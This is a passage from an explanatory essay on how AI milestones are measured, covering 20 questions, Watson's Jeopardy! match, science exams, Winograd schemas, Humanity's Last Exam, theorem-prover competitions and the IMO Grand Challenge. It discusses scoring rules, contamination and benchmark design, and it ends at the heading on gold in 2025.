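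Models that asked better questions generally won more often, but some that asked equally good questions had very different win rates. To find out why, Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished set of questions and answers and asked each to name the object. Stronger models named it more often, which fits the result for Qwen3-8B. Most models narrowed the pool quickly at first, then struggled to tell the last few similar objects apart.

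### What "can play 20 questions" leaves open

A forecast of when a machine will be able to play 20 questions can't be judged unless it specifies details such as who chooses the object. Many people who play against 20Q pick familiar things, while Potash's software drew from a random sample of Wikipedia, which includes subjects such as a dissolved municipality called Høvåg. In *Game of Thought* (2026), an opponent picks the object from a fixed list and gains whatever the questioner loses. This opponent can learn to pick the objects that a machine's usual questions leave until last, so a machine that does well against ordinary players may do much worse here.

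The rules must also specify whether the list is closed and whether the machine can see it. A closed list makes the game easier, even when the list is hidden, if the machine can guess what is on it. For example, a player who knows that the answer is one of the 40 largest cities can ignore every village.

If the rules allow questions about spelling, a program can win without knowing what any of the words mean. It can find any of a million words in 20 questions by asking only whether the word comes before a given point in the dictionary, because each question can split the remaining list almost exactly in half. Potash neither suggested nor forbade questions about spelling, and in one game with 1,024 paragraphs, GPT-5.6 Sol opened by asking whether the subject's name began with a numeral or a letter from A to G. Potash did hide the paragraphs' numbers from the answerer, because otherwise a model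 could have won by repeatedly halving the range of numbers.

Open questions remove the limit of 2²⁰ objects, since "What is it made of?" has many more than two possible answers. Even 20Q goes beyond yes and no, as it begins by asking whether the object is animal, vegetable, mineral or something else, and it accepts answers such as "sometimes" and "doubtful". The game also needs a rule for whether the final guess counts as a turn. Huang and colleagues counted it as one of the 20, which leaves 19 questions. With strict yes/no answers, that would halve the maximum to 524,288 objects.

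An honest answerer can still mislead the questioner. Another Techdirt reader complained that 20Q had failed to guess a tennis racket and then blamed the player, who had said that rackets are sometimes brown. In Potash's early trials, the instructions told the answerer to rely on the paragraph alone. One paragraph was about a Spanish media group, and because it did not mention that Spain is in Europe, the answerer said that the group had no connection with a European country. The questioner had narrowed 32 paragraphs to one with almost perfect splits, but still lost. Potash then rewrote the instructions to allow ordinary knowledge. The rules for a milestone would have to specify whether such a game counts as a loss or is replayed, and whether the machine should have allowed for mistakes, as 20Q does.

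Finally, there is no agreed win rate for a pass. Human performance is an obvious standard, but there is little evidence of how well people play. In the test by Hutson and colleagues, two of the researchers won 96% of their games and two volunteers won 89%. Each person played 40 games, with the same limit of 50 questions. If a machine had to match the volunteers, Llama would fail under the ordinary instructions, where it won 39%, but pass when told to ask open questions, where it won 97%.

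## Question-answering contests and examinations

In a quiz or an examination, the machine answers questions whose answers the organisers already have, so no judge has to decide how human it seems. The questions can cover anything people know, and people need language, knowledge and some reasoning to answer them. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) adds that exams have practical advantages, because their questions vary in difficulty and they produce a score.

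Two questions from their own exam show how much the questions vary. One asks how many chromosomes a human body cell contains, which a program can look up. The other asks how a city could encourage people to save energy, and the right choice is to lower bus and subway fares. A pupil who picks it probably knows that cheap fares persuade people to leave their cars at home, but a machine may reach the same answer another way.

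### How Watson answered a clue

The most famous machine contestant is Watson, which IBM built to play Jeopardy!, an American television quiz. Three contestants see a clue, and the first to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's score, and a wrong answer subtracts it. The clues cover almost any subject and often involve puns. After IBM spent four weeks adapting its existing question-answering program to the game, the program answered only 13% of a sample of 500 clues correctly.

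Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, describe the system that replaced it. Watson could not use the web during play, so it relied on a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. It handled each clue in five steps:

1. Analyse the clue, including what type of thing it asks for, such as a country or a chess move.
2. Search the library and extract several hundred candidate answers.
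3. Run quick checks to pick out the 100 or so most promising candidates.
4. Search again for passages that support each of these, and score the evidence with more than 50 separate programs.
5. Merge candidates that mean the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", then rank them and estimate the probability that the top one is right.

One clue read "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". Watson's library contained the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". One scorer counted shared words and another looked for matching sequences, such as the date, and both rated Ford and Nixon about equally. A third compared the grammar of the clue and the sentence, and it scored Nixon higher because he was the one pardoned. Other scorers checked facts about time and place. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates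 were Cervantes and Thoreau, and Watson ruled out Thoreau because he was born in 1817.

None of the scorers was reliable alone, so IBM ran the system on old clues with known answers and used machine learning to weight each score. The first search limited the system's accuracy, because the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for only about 85% of clues. Each clue took two hours on a single processor, so IBM spread the work over about 2,500 processor cores and cut the time to three to five seconds.

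Some of Watson's software was also useful outside the television quiz, although it was still a system for finding short factual answers. IBM tested it on the plainer questions of TREC, a long-running research evaluation, where the company's older program had scored below 50%. Watson's software got 51% right without adaptation and 67% with it.

### Deciding when to buzz

Watson had to estimate the probability that its top answer was right, because a wrong answer costs money. Suppose a system would get 40 of 100 clues right if it answered them all. With perfect confidence estimates, it could answer only the 50 clues it was surest of and get 40 of those right, or 80%. With worthless estimates, it would be right 40% of the time however few it answered. In nearly 2,000 past games, the winners typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right.

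Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, explain that Watson normally buzzed if its confidence was at least 50%. At that level, a clue's value is as likely to be added as subtracted. The best threshold is actually a little lower, because a contestant who stays silent leaves the clue to the opponents. Let *G* be the increase in a contestant's chance of winning the game after a right answer, and let *N* be the change, a negative number, after staying silent. A wrong answer costs *G* and also leaves the clue to the opponents, so it changes the chance by about *N* − *G*. A contestant who is right with probability *c* should therefore buzz if

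*cG* + (1 − *c*)(*N* − *G*) ≥ *N*, which means *c* ≥ *G*/(2*G* − *N*).

For a $1,000 clue early in a game between average human players, Tesauro and colleagues estimated *G* at 3.25 percentage points and *N* at −0.96, which gives a threshold of about 44%. The threshold can change much more near the end of a game. In one practice game, Watson's lead before the last ordinary clue was so large that a wrong answer would have left it no worse off than not answering, so the threshold fell to zero.

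### The 2011 match

In a two-game match televised in February 2011, Watson played Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, another champion. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

People argued most about the buzzer. Contestants may press it only after a light comes on, and pressing early locks them out for about a quarter of a second. IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy* reports that Watson received each clue as a text file when it appeared on the screen. It received a signal when the light came on and pressed a real buzzer with a robotic finger. Markoff's (2011) *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’* reports that it could do this in as little as 10 milliseconds when its confidence was high. In one round it was first on 24 of the 30 clues. The humans could sometimes beat it by anticipating the light.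 IBM called the arrangement fair, and both men said that Watson's speed was not necessarily an unfair advantage. Jennings later joked in TheWrap's *What ‘Jeopardy’ Champ Ken Jennings Learned From Watson*, however, that he could not buzz with perfect timing whenever he knew an answer.

The buzzer makes the scores a poor measure of knowledge. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that Watson would win the buzz 70% of the time against two players as good as Jennings and Rutter, whereas three equally quick players who all wanted to answer would each win it a third of the time. Scientific American's *Oh, the humanity* points out that timing decided a practice round a month before the broadcast, because every answer was right. Betting and other tactics mattered too. In simulations, better tactics raised Watson's win rate from 50% to 70% without any improvement in its answers.

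IBM and the producers had also agreed to leave out clues that used pictures, sound or video, and clues that needed a spoken explanation from the host. In one category of the second kind, contestants had to split a word into two postal abbreviations ("Vain" gives Virginia and Indiana). The second exclusion matters more for general intelligence, because following new instructions for an unfamiliar task is close to what people mean by the term.

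Watson's best-known mistake came on the final clue of the first game, which was in the category "U.S. Cities" and called for a city whose two largest airports had names connected with the Second World War. Watson answered Toronto, whereas even a person who knew nothing about airports would have named an American city. Watson had very low confidence in the answer and had bet only $947, but every player must answer the final clue. David Ferrucci, who led the project, explained that category titles were often a poor guide to the type of answer, so the system gave this one little weight.

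### An eighth-grade science exam

In October 2015 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle invited programmers to enter the Allen AI Science Challenge. Their software had to answer multiple-choice science questions written for American eighth-graders, who are about 13 years old. Of the 780 teams that took part, 170 submitted a final program. To stop people from answering by hand, the organisers hid the 2,583 real test questions among more than 18,000 artificial ones.

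Chaim Linhart of Israel won the $50,000 first prize with 59.31%. The next two entrants scored just over 58%. Random choice among the four options would score 25%, and a simple search of Wikipedia scored 40.7%.

Linhart's program combined 15 statistical models. It relied mainly on information retrieval, searching textbooks, quiz websites and Wikipedia for text that matched the question and each option. Linhart estimated that retrieval alone could score as much as 55%. The rest of the score came from clues in how examiners write questions, unrelated to science, such as the length of the options and whether one of them was "none of the above".

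The multiple-choice format also inflated the score. A program that knows a fraction *k* of the answers and picks at random among four options for the rest scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 59.31% then corresponds to knowing about 46% of the answers, and the Wikipedia search's 40.7% to knowing 21%. This correction is rough, because a search program's answers do not divide neatly into known and guessed, but it shows why a 60% pass mark is much easier to reach on four-option questions than on questions that require a written answer.

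All three prizewinners thought a score of 80% would require deeper reasoning about what the questions meant. In 2019 the institute's own system, Aristo, scored more than 90% on the multiple-choice part of New York State's eighth-grade science exam, largely because of new language models. That result excluded questions with diagrams, much as the Jeopardy! match had excluded pictures, and questions with written answers, which a person has to mark.

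### The trophy and the suitcase

Hector Levesque designed the pronoun questions of the Winograd Schema Challenge so that retrieval and word statistics would not be enough to answer them. His standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The question is what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but it changes to the suitcase if "small" replaces "large".

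The examiner picks one sentence of the pair at random. A rule such as always choosing the noun nearest the pronoun, or the one that comes first, uses something the two sentences share, so it gives the same answer to both and is right exactly half the time. The changed word is the only useful clue, and people use it by thinking about how objects fit into containers.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains the other rules. A sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant is too easy, since pills cannot be pregnant. A sentence about a racing car that passed a school bus because "it" was going fast is also too easy, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. Good pairs were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the main collection never reached 300 sentences.

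Programs still scored close to chance in 2018. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and others reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another group had reached 90.1%. People score about 95%. The new systems were language models with further training on similar questions. One way to use such a model is to replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and see which sentence the model rates as more probable. Levesque's rules excluded questions that could be answered by simple counts of which words appear together, but a language model's statistics cover the whole sentence, including the word "too". *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) acknowledges that the original proposal did not anticipate how subtle such patterns could be.

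Some people had expected this in 2011. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that the challenge would produce clever techniques for one narrow type of sentence but no progress on understanding. The language researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he achieved his result.

The test also had flaws. Other researchers found that simple word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree falls through a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs far more often than trees. But these associations explain little of the 90% score, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%. Kocijan and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which Elazar and others blamed word associations, lenient scoring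 and leaks from the training text. When Elazar's group corrected for all three problems, the scores of existing models dropped significantly.

Winograd tests measure whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. Today's language models can do far more than that, but the evidence comes from other tests. Forecasters nevertheless included Winograd scores in their criteria for general AI, along with scores on the SAT college entrance exam.

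### Humanity's Last Exam

By early 2025, leading models were scoring above 90% on popular multi-subject exams. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI responded with a much harder one, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Its questions came from nearly 1,000 specialists in 50 countries, with $500,000 in prizes for the best. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest need a short exact answer.

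Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed, while a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model answered correctly, since that might have been a lucky guess. About 13,000 questions passed this stage after more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve them, and the organisers published 2,500 and kept others private.

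The first scores ranged from 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 13.4% for its o3-mini. Phan and colleagues presented this as a large gap between models and experts, though they acknowledged that excluding questions models could already answer partly explained it. Excluding those questions left plenty of room for later models to improve, but it makes the first scores a poor measure of how far behind experts the models were. No single expert would do well either, since the questions cover more than 100 subjects.

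Phan and colleagues thought models might score above 50% by the end of 2025. They added that a high score would show expert performance on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself show that a model could do research or was an AGI.

When a model can use tools, its score depends on how well it searches as well as on what it has learned and can work out. Before settling the final set, the organisers looked for questions that a model got right with web search and wrong without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. Better search tools than those available at the time may find more, and a model with web access might find the published answers. The same problem arose in Watson's time, when TREC allowed programs to use the web and gave them a week for 500 questions, while Watson had a few seconds per question and only its own library.

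The exam's answers have also been disputed. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. After complaints, the organisers corrected or removed some questions. In a later check of 200 questions, experts disagreed with the official answer to 15.4%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be from about 11% to 21%. For biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if disagreement from a single expert was enough.

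Phan and colleagues reply that the experts are sometimes mistaken. In several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed. Some questions also draw on the contributor's own experiments, which are hard to check against published work. This is a reasonable defence of those answers, but it means outsiders must sometimes trust the examiner.

If all the disputed answers were wrong, a perfect expert would score only about 85%. A model that scored 95% would have to be repeating some of the exam's mistakes, which would suggest that it had seen the answers. The organisers plan a regularly updated version. It should contain fewer errors, but scores from different dates will be harder to compare.

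### Questions a model has already seen

Test questions can easily get into a model's training text, a problem known as contamination. The Winograd sentences have been on the web for more than a decade, and Humanity's Last Exam is public too. If a model has memorised the answers to a quarter of an exam and can solve 40% of the remaining questions, it scores 25% + 0.75 × 40% = 55%, and readers can't tell from the score alone how much of it came from memorisation.

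A private set of equally hard questions can expose the problem, because the same model would score only 40% on it, 15 points lower. Phan and colleagues kept some questions back for this reason. For Watson's practice games, IBM similarly used clues from recorded episodes that had not yet aired. Private questions do not stay private forever, however, because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to the company's computers.

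Another check is to reword the questions, since a person who understands the trophy sentence will also understand a paraphrase. *WinoWhat* (2025), a collection of paraphrased pronoun questions, cites experiments from 2020 in which changing the tense or gender, or substituting a synonym, made models less reliable on Winograd sentences.

A developer can also raise a program's score without using any of the test's questions, by training it on thousands of similar ones. The 90.1% Winograd result depended on such training. Kocijan and colleagues write that there is no point in training a program specifically for these sentences, because they were meant to test programs that could already work out what pronouns refer to in general. Pupils also practise on past papers, but they can usually do other things with the language too.

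### The price of a wrong answer

Most AI exams count only right answers. A wrong answer then scores the same as a blank, so a model should always guess. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *w* points, guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above *w*/(1 + *w*). In Jeopardy!, *w* is 1 for an ordinary clue, which gives Watson's default threshold of 50%. With five options and *w* = 1/4, a random guess gains nothing on average.

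Humanity's Last Exam asks models to state their confidence in their answers, but the stated confidence does not affect their accuracy score. Phan and colleagues compared stated confidence with accuracy and found average errors of 73 to 89 percentage points. A model that gave 90% confidence for every answer and got 5% right would have an error of 85 points. If Watson had been this overconfident, it would have buzzed on nearly every clue and lost money on most of them.

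Leading models still differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with its AA-Omniscience exam, by calculating the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly.

A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate does not show that a model is knowledgeable. But the rate can change which model ranks higher. The table shows two imaginary models on an exam of 100 questions. Model A guesses wrongly on 60% of the questions it does not get right, and Model B on 10%.

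| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, no penalty | Score, one point off per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 24 | 16 | 60 | 36 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 50 | 45 |

Only Model A passes if the pass mark is 55 with no penalty for wrong answers, while only Model B passes if the pass mark is 40 and each wrong answer loses a point.

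## Competitions between automated theorem provers

Since 1996, researchers have held a yearly contest for programs that find mathematical proofs in a formal language. A program can check every step of such a proof without an answer key. This avoids a problem with exams, whose official answers can be wrong, as the disputes over Humanity's Last Exam show.

### How a prover searches

An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for a formal proof without human help. Its input is a set of axioms, which are statements assumed to be true, and a conjecture, which is the statement to prove. Someone must first translate both into a logical language.

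Most leading provers work by contradiction. They add the negation of the conjecture to the axioms and derive consequences until they reach an impossibility. Suppose the axioms say that Anna is a parent of Ben, Ben is a parent of Carla, and, for any people X, Y and Z, if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z. The conjecture is that Carla has a grandparent, so the prover assumes that she has none.

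| Line | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna is a parent of Ben | Axiom |
| 2 | Ben is a parent of Carla | Axiom |
| 3 | X is not a parent of Y, or Y is not a parent of Z, or X is a grandparent of Z | Axiom |
| 4 | X is not a grandparent of Carla | Opposite of the conjecture |
| 5 | X is not a parent of Y, or Y is not a parent of Carla | Lines 3 and 4, with Z = Carla |
| 6 | X is not a parent of Ben | Lines 2 and 5, with Y = Ben |
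| 7 | Contradiction | Lines 1 and 6, with X = Anna |

Line 3 is the axiom about grandparents, rewritten as three alternatives, at least one of which must be true. Line 4 rules out the third alternative when Z is Carla, which leaves the two in line 5. Each later step removes another alternative, and when none remain, the assumption that Carla has no grandparent must be false.

The hard part is choosing which lines to combine. Lines 2 and 3 also imply that either Carla is not a parent of Z or Ben is a grandparent of Z, which is true but doesn't help here. On a hard problem, a prover can derive millions of useless statements. It usually works on the shortest ones first, because they have the fewest alternatives and a contradiction has none. Some of the search strategies in a prover called mrs take the oldest statement every fifth or sixth time, so that long ones eventually get used.

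If the conjecture does not follow from the axioms, the search for a proof may never end. Some programs therefore look for a counterexample, a small imaginary world in which the axioms are true and the conjecture is false. They try worlds with one object, then two, and so on. A world containing only Anna, Ben and Carla is enough to show that the axioms do not imply that Carla has a child.

### Checking a proof

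A formal proof is written so that a program can check every step. In the format described in ProoVer's *Proof Structure*, it is a sequence of inference steps that includes the negated conjecture and ends in "false", much like the table above. To check line 6, the program takes lines 2 and 5, replaces Y with Ben and tests whether the result matches. Because the checker does not have to search, a simple program can verify a proof that only a powerful prover could find.

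Proof checkers can have faults too. The first contest for them, which Geoff Sutcliffe announced in *ProoVer-2026* (2026), was held in July 2026. The checkers had to tell valid proofs apart from "evil" ones containing deliberate errors.

Even a perfect checker shows only that the conclusion follows from the axioms. If someone enters the wrong axioms, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong result.

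### Choosing the problems

The provers' own contest is the CADE ATP System Competition, or CASC. (CADE is the Conference on Automated Deduction, and ATP stands for automated theorem proving.) Its organisers describe it in TPTP's *The CADE ATP System Competition* (2026) as the world championship for fully automatic systems. The thirty-first contest, CASC-J13, took place in Lisbon on 27 July 2026. Its rules appear in Sutcliffe (2026), *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*. Twenty-three systems competed, including three older provers that the organisers ran for comparison. There were four divisions:

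- First-order theorems are statements about objects and their relations, like the example about grandparents.
- Higher-order theorems can also refer to all properties or functions, as in "Anna and Ben share every property".
- Unit equality problems consist entirely of single equations, as in much of algebra.
- First-order non-theorems are problems with no contradiction to find, so the program has to describe a world that satisfies the statements.

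The problems come from a public library called TPTP, short for Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers. Each has a difficulty rating from 0 (easy) to 1 (unsolved), based on how existing provers have performed on it. The organisers normally use only problems rated from 0.21 to 0.99, because a problem does not help to rank the entrants if nearly all of them or none of them can solve it.

Developers know the library well, so Sutcliffe takes several steps to stop them from tuning their provers to it. He releases the latest version only after the contest has started. The selection favours problems new to that version until they make up half of each category or run out, and it limits the number of near-duplicates. The organisers remove comments, shuffle the statements and turn some equations around, so that a program cannot easily recognise a problem. Entrants may not store solutions or any other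 information about individual problems. Any machine learning they use must produce methods that work on unseen problems.

These precautions have had less effect than the rules suggest. According to TPTP's results for 2025, only 43 of the 500 first-order theorems were new, and none of the higher-order or unit equality problems were. Vampire, the winner, solved 92% of the old first-order problems and 77% of the new ones. E, a long-established prover from Stuttgart, solved 76% and 37%. The new problems may have been harder, but that might not explain the whole gap, because Prover9, a 2009 program that the organisers run unchanged every year, fell only from 24% to 19%. Some of the current provers' advantage on old problems may come from tuning, though 43 new problems are too few to be sure.

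The rules also allow developers to tune their programs extensively for particular kinds of problem. E's developer tested about 1,615 search strategies on versions of the library and put 420 of them into the program, which decides which to run using features such as the number of statements. A new version of Prover9 keeps the basic inference methods but has 96 strategies and a learned rule for choosing among them. Its developers expected it to beat the 2009 version by about a third. That improvement is useful to anyone with similar problems to solve, but it comes mostly from managing the search better.

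### Scoring the provers

Each prover works on one problem at a time, and all run on identical computers with eight-core processors. The time limit is 180 seconds per problem in both the first-order and higher-order divisions (TPTP, 2026). Nobody may adjust the settings between problems in a division.

The prover that solves the most problems with an acceptable proof or counterexample wins the division, and average solving time breaks ties. A prover can therefore lose to one that solved fewer problems if it doesn't print its solutions. In the 2024 results for one type of non-theorem, TPTP lists iProver first, with 85 problems solved, and Vampire below it, with 107, because iProver gave a solution for every problem it solved and Vampire gave none.

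Before the contest, the organisers also give the provers conjectures that do not follow from the given axioms. A program that claims to prove one must be repaired or withdrawn, so a program cannot benefit from guessing, unlike a student taking a multiple-choice exam. Software checks the structure of each proof, but a panel of researchers decides whether proofs are acceptable, including whether their steps are small enough.

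### Vampire's two clean sweeps

Vampire won all four divisions in 2026, according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026). CIIRC CTU's *The Vampire theorem prover dominates all eight categories at the world championship* (2025) reports that Vampire had won all eight divisions held in 2025, which no system had done before. According to its own team, Vampire has won at least one division every year since 1999.

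The 2025 results show how large its lead was. The table counts every problem solved, with or without a printed solution, and includes the 2024 version of Vampire where the organisers ran it for comparison.

| Division in 2025 | Problems | Vampire 2025 | Vampire 2024 | Best other prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order theorems | 500 | 455 | 466 | CSI_Enigma, 402 |
| Higher-order theorems | 500 | 449 | 455 | Zipperposition, 415 |
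| Unit equality | 300 | 263 | 258 | Twee, 258 |
| Theorems with arithmetic | 150 | 131 | 123 | cvc5, 108 |
| Typed non-theorems | 150 | 110 | Not run | iProver, 86 |
| Effectively propositional (a simpler logic) | 200 | 186 | Not run | iProver, 168 |
| Sledgehammer (problems from a proof assistant) | 1,000 | 434 | 441 | E, 429 |
| I Challenge yoU (problems from entrants) | 101 | 69 | 70 | CSI_Enigma, 46 |

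The 2024 version solved more problems than its successor in four of the six divisions where both ran. In three of those four, it received no credit for proofs, so it would not have won under the ranking rule. Still, a team can win every division with a program that solves no more problems than the previous year's version.

Some margins are also small. In unit equality, Vampire beat Twee by only five problems. Twee solved seven that no other prover solved, so Vampire must have solved at least 12 that Twee did not. If the two provers were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would occur about 36% of the time. With a different random choice of problems, Twee might well have won, as it did in 2023.

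The winner also doesn't solve every problem its rivals can. In the Sledgehammer division, E solved 36 problems that none of the other provers, including both versions of Vampire, solved. Running several provers can therefore produce more proofs than running the winner alone.

### Winning without a fixed standard

CASC's exact rules leave little room for argument about who won, but a win does not represent a fixed level of ability. If every prover improved so much that most could solve nearly all of today's contest problems, the difficulty ratings of those problems would fall below 0.21, and the organisers would replace them with harder ones. Scores could then stay the same even though every prover was much better. In Shieber's terms, CASC lacks absoluteness, because a prover only has to beat the other entrants.

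Sutcliffe calls the 2009 version of Prover9 the contest's "fixed point", against which people can judge progress. It solved 127 of 500 first-order theorems in 2023, by TPTP's count, and 119 in 2025. Since the program had not changed and the difference could easily be chance, the two sets of problems were probably about equally hard for it. This makes it more reasonable to compare other provers' scores between those years. But a single program is only a rough gauge of difficulty, because problems that are hard for Prover9 may be easy for a prover that uses different methods.

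A fixed set of problems gives a clearer measure of progress. Janota (2025), in *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*, tested the prover Vampire on a set from a collaboration that had worked out which of several thousand simple equations imply which others. Vampire proved every implication that holds and refuted the vast majority of those that do not. This result would still stand if a better prover appeared, and anyone could test the new prover on the same implications. However, once a prover has proved every true implication, the set can no longer show improvement in finding proofs.

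Results in these competitions are weak evidence about general intelligence, because the entrants only search for proofs and counterexamples. They cannot read a problem in English or decide that a question is worth asking. Even very impressive results have come from narrow programs. In 1996 EQP, an ancestor of Prover9, settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra open since the 1930s. It did this by manipulating equations and could not have explained what the result meant. Twee, which is even more specialised, nearly matched Vampire in the unit equality division but cannot enter the others.

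### Language models at CASC

The rules don't exclude language models by name, but they rule out the largest ones because every system must be delivered as a package that runs on the contest's computers, and those models need far more powerful hardware. Systems must also be fully automatic, perform the same when rerun, and use general methods. A team could enter one of the largest models in the demonstration division, where it may supply its own computers, but systems there receive no ranking or trophy.

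Developers could also find it hard to show that their language model complies with the ban on stored solutions, because the TPTP library and many of its solutions are public and the model may have memorised some of them.

No entrant in 2026 reported using a language model to search for proofs. However, one team, from the University of Montpellier, had little time and used a language model extensively to write the code for its prover, VIP. VIP was a conventional prover and ran without the model. Its developers did not expect it to match Vampire or E.

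Vampire can now choose which statement to work on next using small neural networks built for that one decision, not language models. The team trained them on the TPTP library and tested them on problems left out of the training. The networks did worse on those than on the training problems, but still better than Vampire's usual method. Language models that write proofs for the checker Lean have mostly worked on other problems, including those of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

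## The Mathematical Olympiad as a milestone

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly mathematics contest for school pupils. Each country sends up to six contestants, who work alone on three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. The problems cover algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging). None of them requires university mathematics, but a contestant has to find an idea that is not obvious from the question and then write a complete proof. Each problem is worth up to seven points, with some credit for partial progress, so a perfect score is 42.

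The Olympiad's organisers choose new problems every year and keep them secret until the exam, so training-data contamination is less of a worry than in most tests of AI. Hundreds of the world's best young mathematicians take the same exam, so a machine's score can be compared with theirs.

### A gold line that moves

The score needed for a gold medal varies from year to year. The organisers give medals to about half of the contestants and aim for one gold to every two silvers and three bronzes, so roughly the top twelfth win gold. Ties at the boundary can raise that share. The Express Tribune reports that 67 of the 630 contestants, or about 11%, won gold in 2025. The table shows how much the gold boundary has moved and what a score of 28, or four complete solutions, would have earned each year.

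| Year | Points needed for gold | Medal for 28 points | Complete solutions needed for gold, if partial ones earn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24 | Gold | 4 |
| 2022 | 34 | Bronze | 5 |
| 2023 | 32 | Silver | 5 |
| 2024 | 29 | Silver | 5 |
| 2025 | 35 | Silver | 5 |

Some of this movement is fair because it adjusts for how hard each paper is, but it also means that a forecast of "gold" is partly a forecast of how a few hundred teenage contestants will do.

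Six problems are also a small sample. Suppose a system can solve 70% of Olympiad problems and needs to solve five of the six for a gold medal. If the problems are equally hard, it will succeed about 42% of the time. If three laboratories enter systems of that quality, there is about an 80% chance that at least one can announce a gold medal.

### The rules of the Grand Challenge

The *IMO Grand Challenge*, proposed in 2019, was to build an AI that can win a gold medal. Its proposers knew this wording was ambiguous and drafted rules to make it precise. They included the computer scientist Daniel Selsam, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, and Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean.

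Lean is a programming language for formal statements and proofs. An easy problem from the first Olympiad, in 1959, is to prove that the fraction (21*n* + 4)/(14*n* + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number *n*. In Lean, this is written `Nat.Coprime (21 * n + 4) (14 * n + 3)`, which means the two numbers have no common factor above 1. The proof is that any common factor must also divide 3(14*n* + 3) − 2(21*n* + 4), which equals 1. A human marker accepts that sentence at once, but Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that checks proofs, has to verify every step.

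Under the proposed rules, the machine receives each problem in Lean and must return its proof in Lean. This removes arguments about whether a marker was too generous to a vague proof or whether the machine misread the question. Lean's kernel must be able to check each proof within ten minutes, about as long as a human judge spends on a script. Without this limit, a machine could submit a "proof" that required the checker to work through billions of cases, leaving the checker to do the search. There is no partial credit, because the kernel can only accept or reject a proof. This makes the challenge harder than the contest, as the last column of the table shows. In 2024 a pupil could win gold with four complete solutions and one point on another problem, whereas a machine would have needed five complete solutions.

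The machine has the same four and a half hours as the contestants for each set of three problems, but it may use as much computing power as its makers can afford. Ten thousand processors running for one session do as much work as a single processor running for about five years, so the shared time limit makes the conditions only loosely equal.

Under the remaining rules, the makers must release the system as open source before the first day of the contest, other people must be able to reproduce its results easily, and the system may not query the internet. These rules prevent anyone from adjusting the program after seeing the problems, looking up a solution, or choosing the best of many secret runs.

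The group called all this a preliminary proposal, and it doesn't settle how to handle the many Olympiad problems that require an answer as well as a proof. The first problem of 2024 is to find all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊*n*α⌋ is a multiple of *n* for every positive whole number *n* (the brackets mean rounding down). The answer is the even integers. Stating this answer in the Lean version gives away part of the problem. But if the machine has to fill in the answer, it could write "the set of all α with this property" and prove that trivially, so somebody still has to decide what counts as an answer.

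### Silver in 2024

Google DeepMind came close to gold in July 2024 with two specialised systems. AlphaProof, which wrote proofs in Lean, combined a language model with the learning method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. It trained by attempting a huge number of formal problems and learning from the proofs that Lean accepted. During the contest, it generated variations of the contest problems and kept training on them. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry in its own formal language.

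AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems completely, scoring 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including problem six, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. The systems scored no points on the two combinatorics problems. Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former Olympiad gold medallists, marked the solutions.

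People translated the problems into formal language by hand for the systems, help that no contestant gets. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while contestants have nine hours for the whole paper. The systems earned their 28 points with real mathematics, but because they worked under different conditions, "silver-medal standard" described only their score.

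### Gold in 2025

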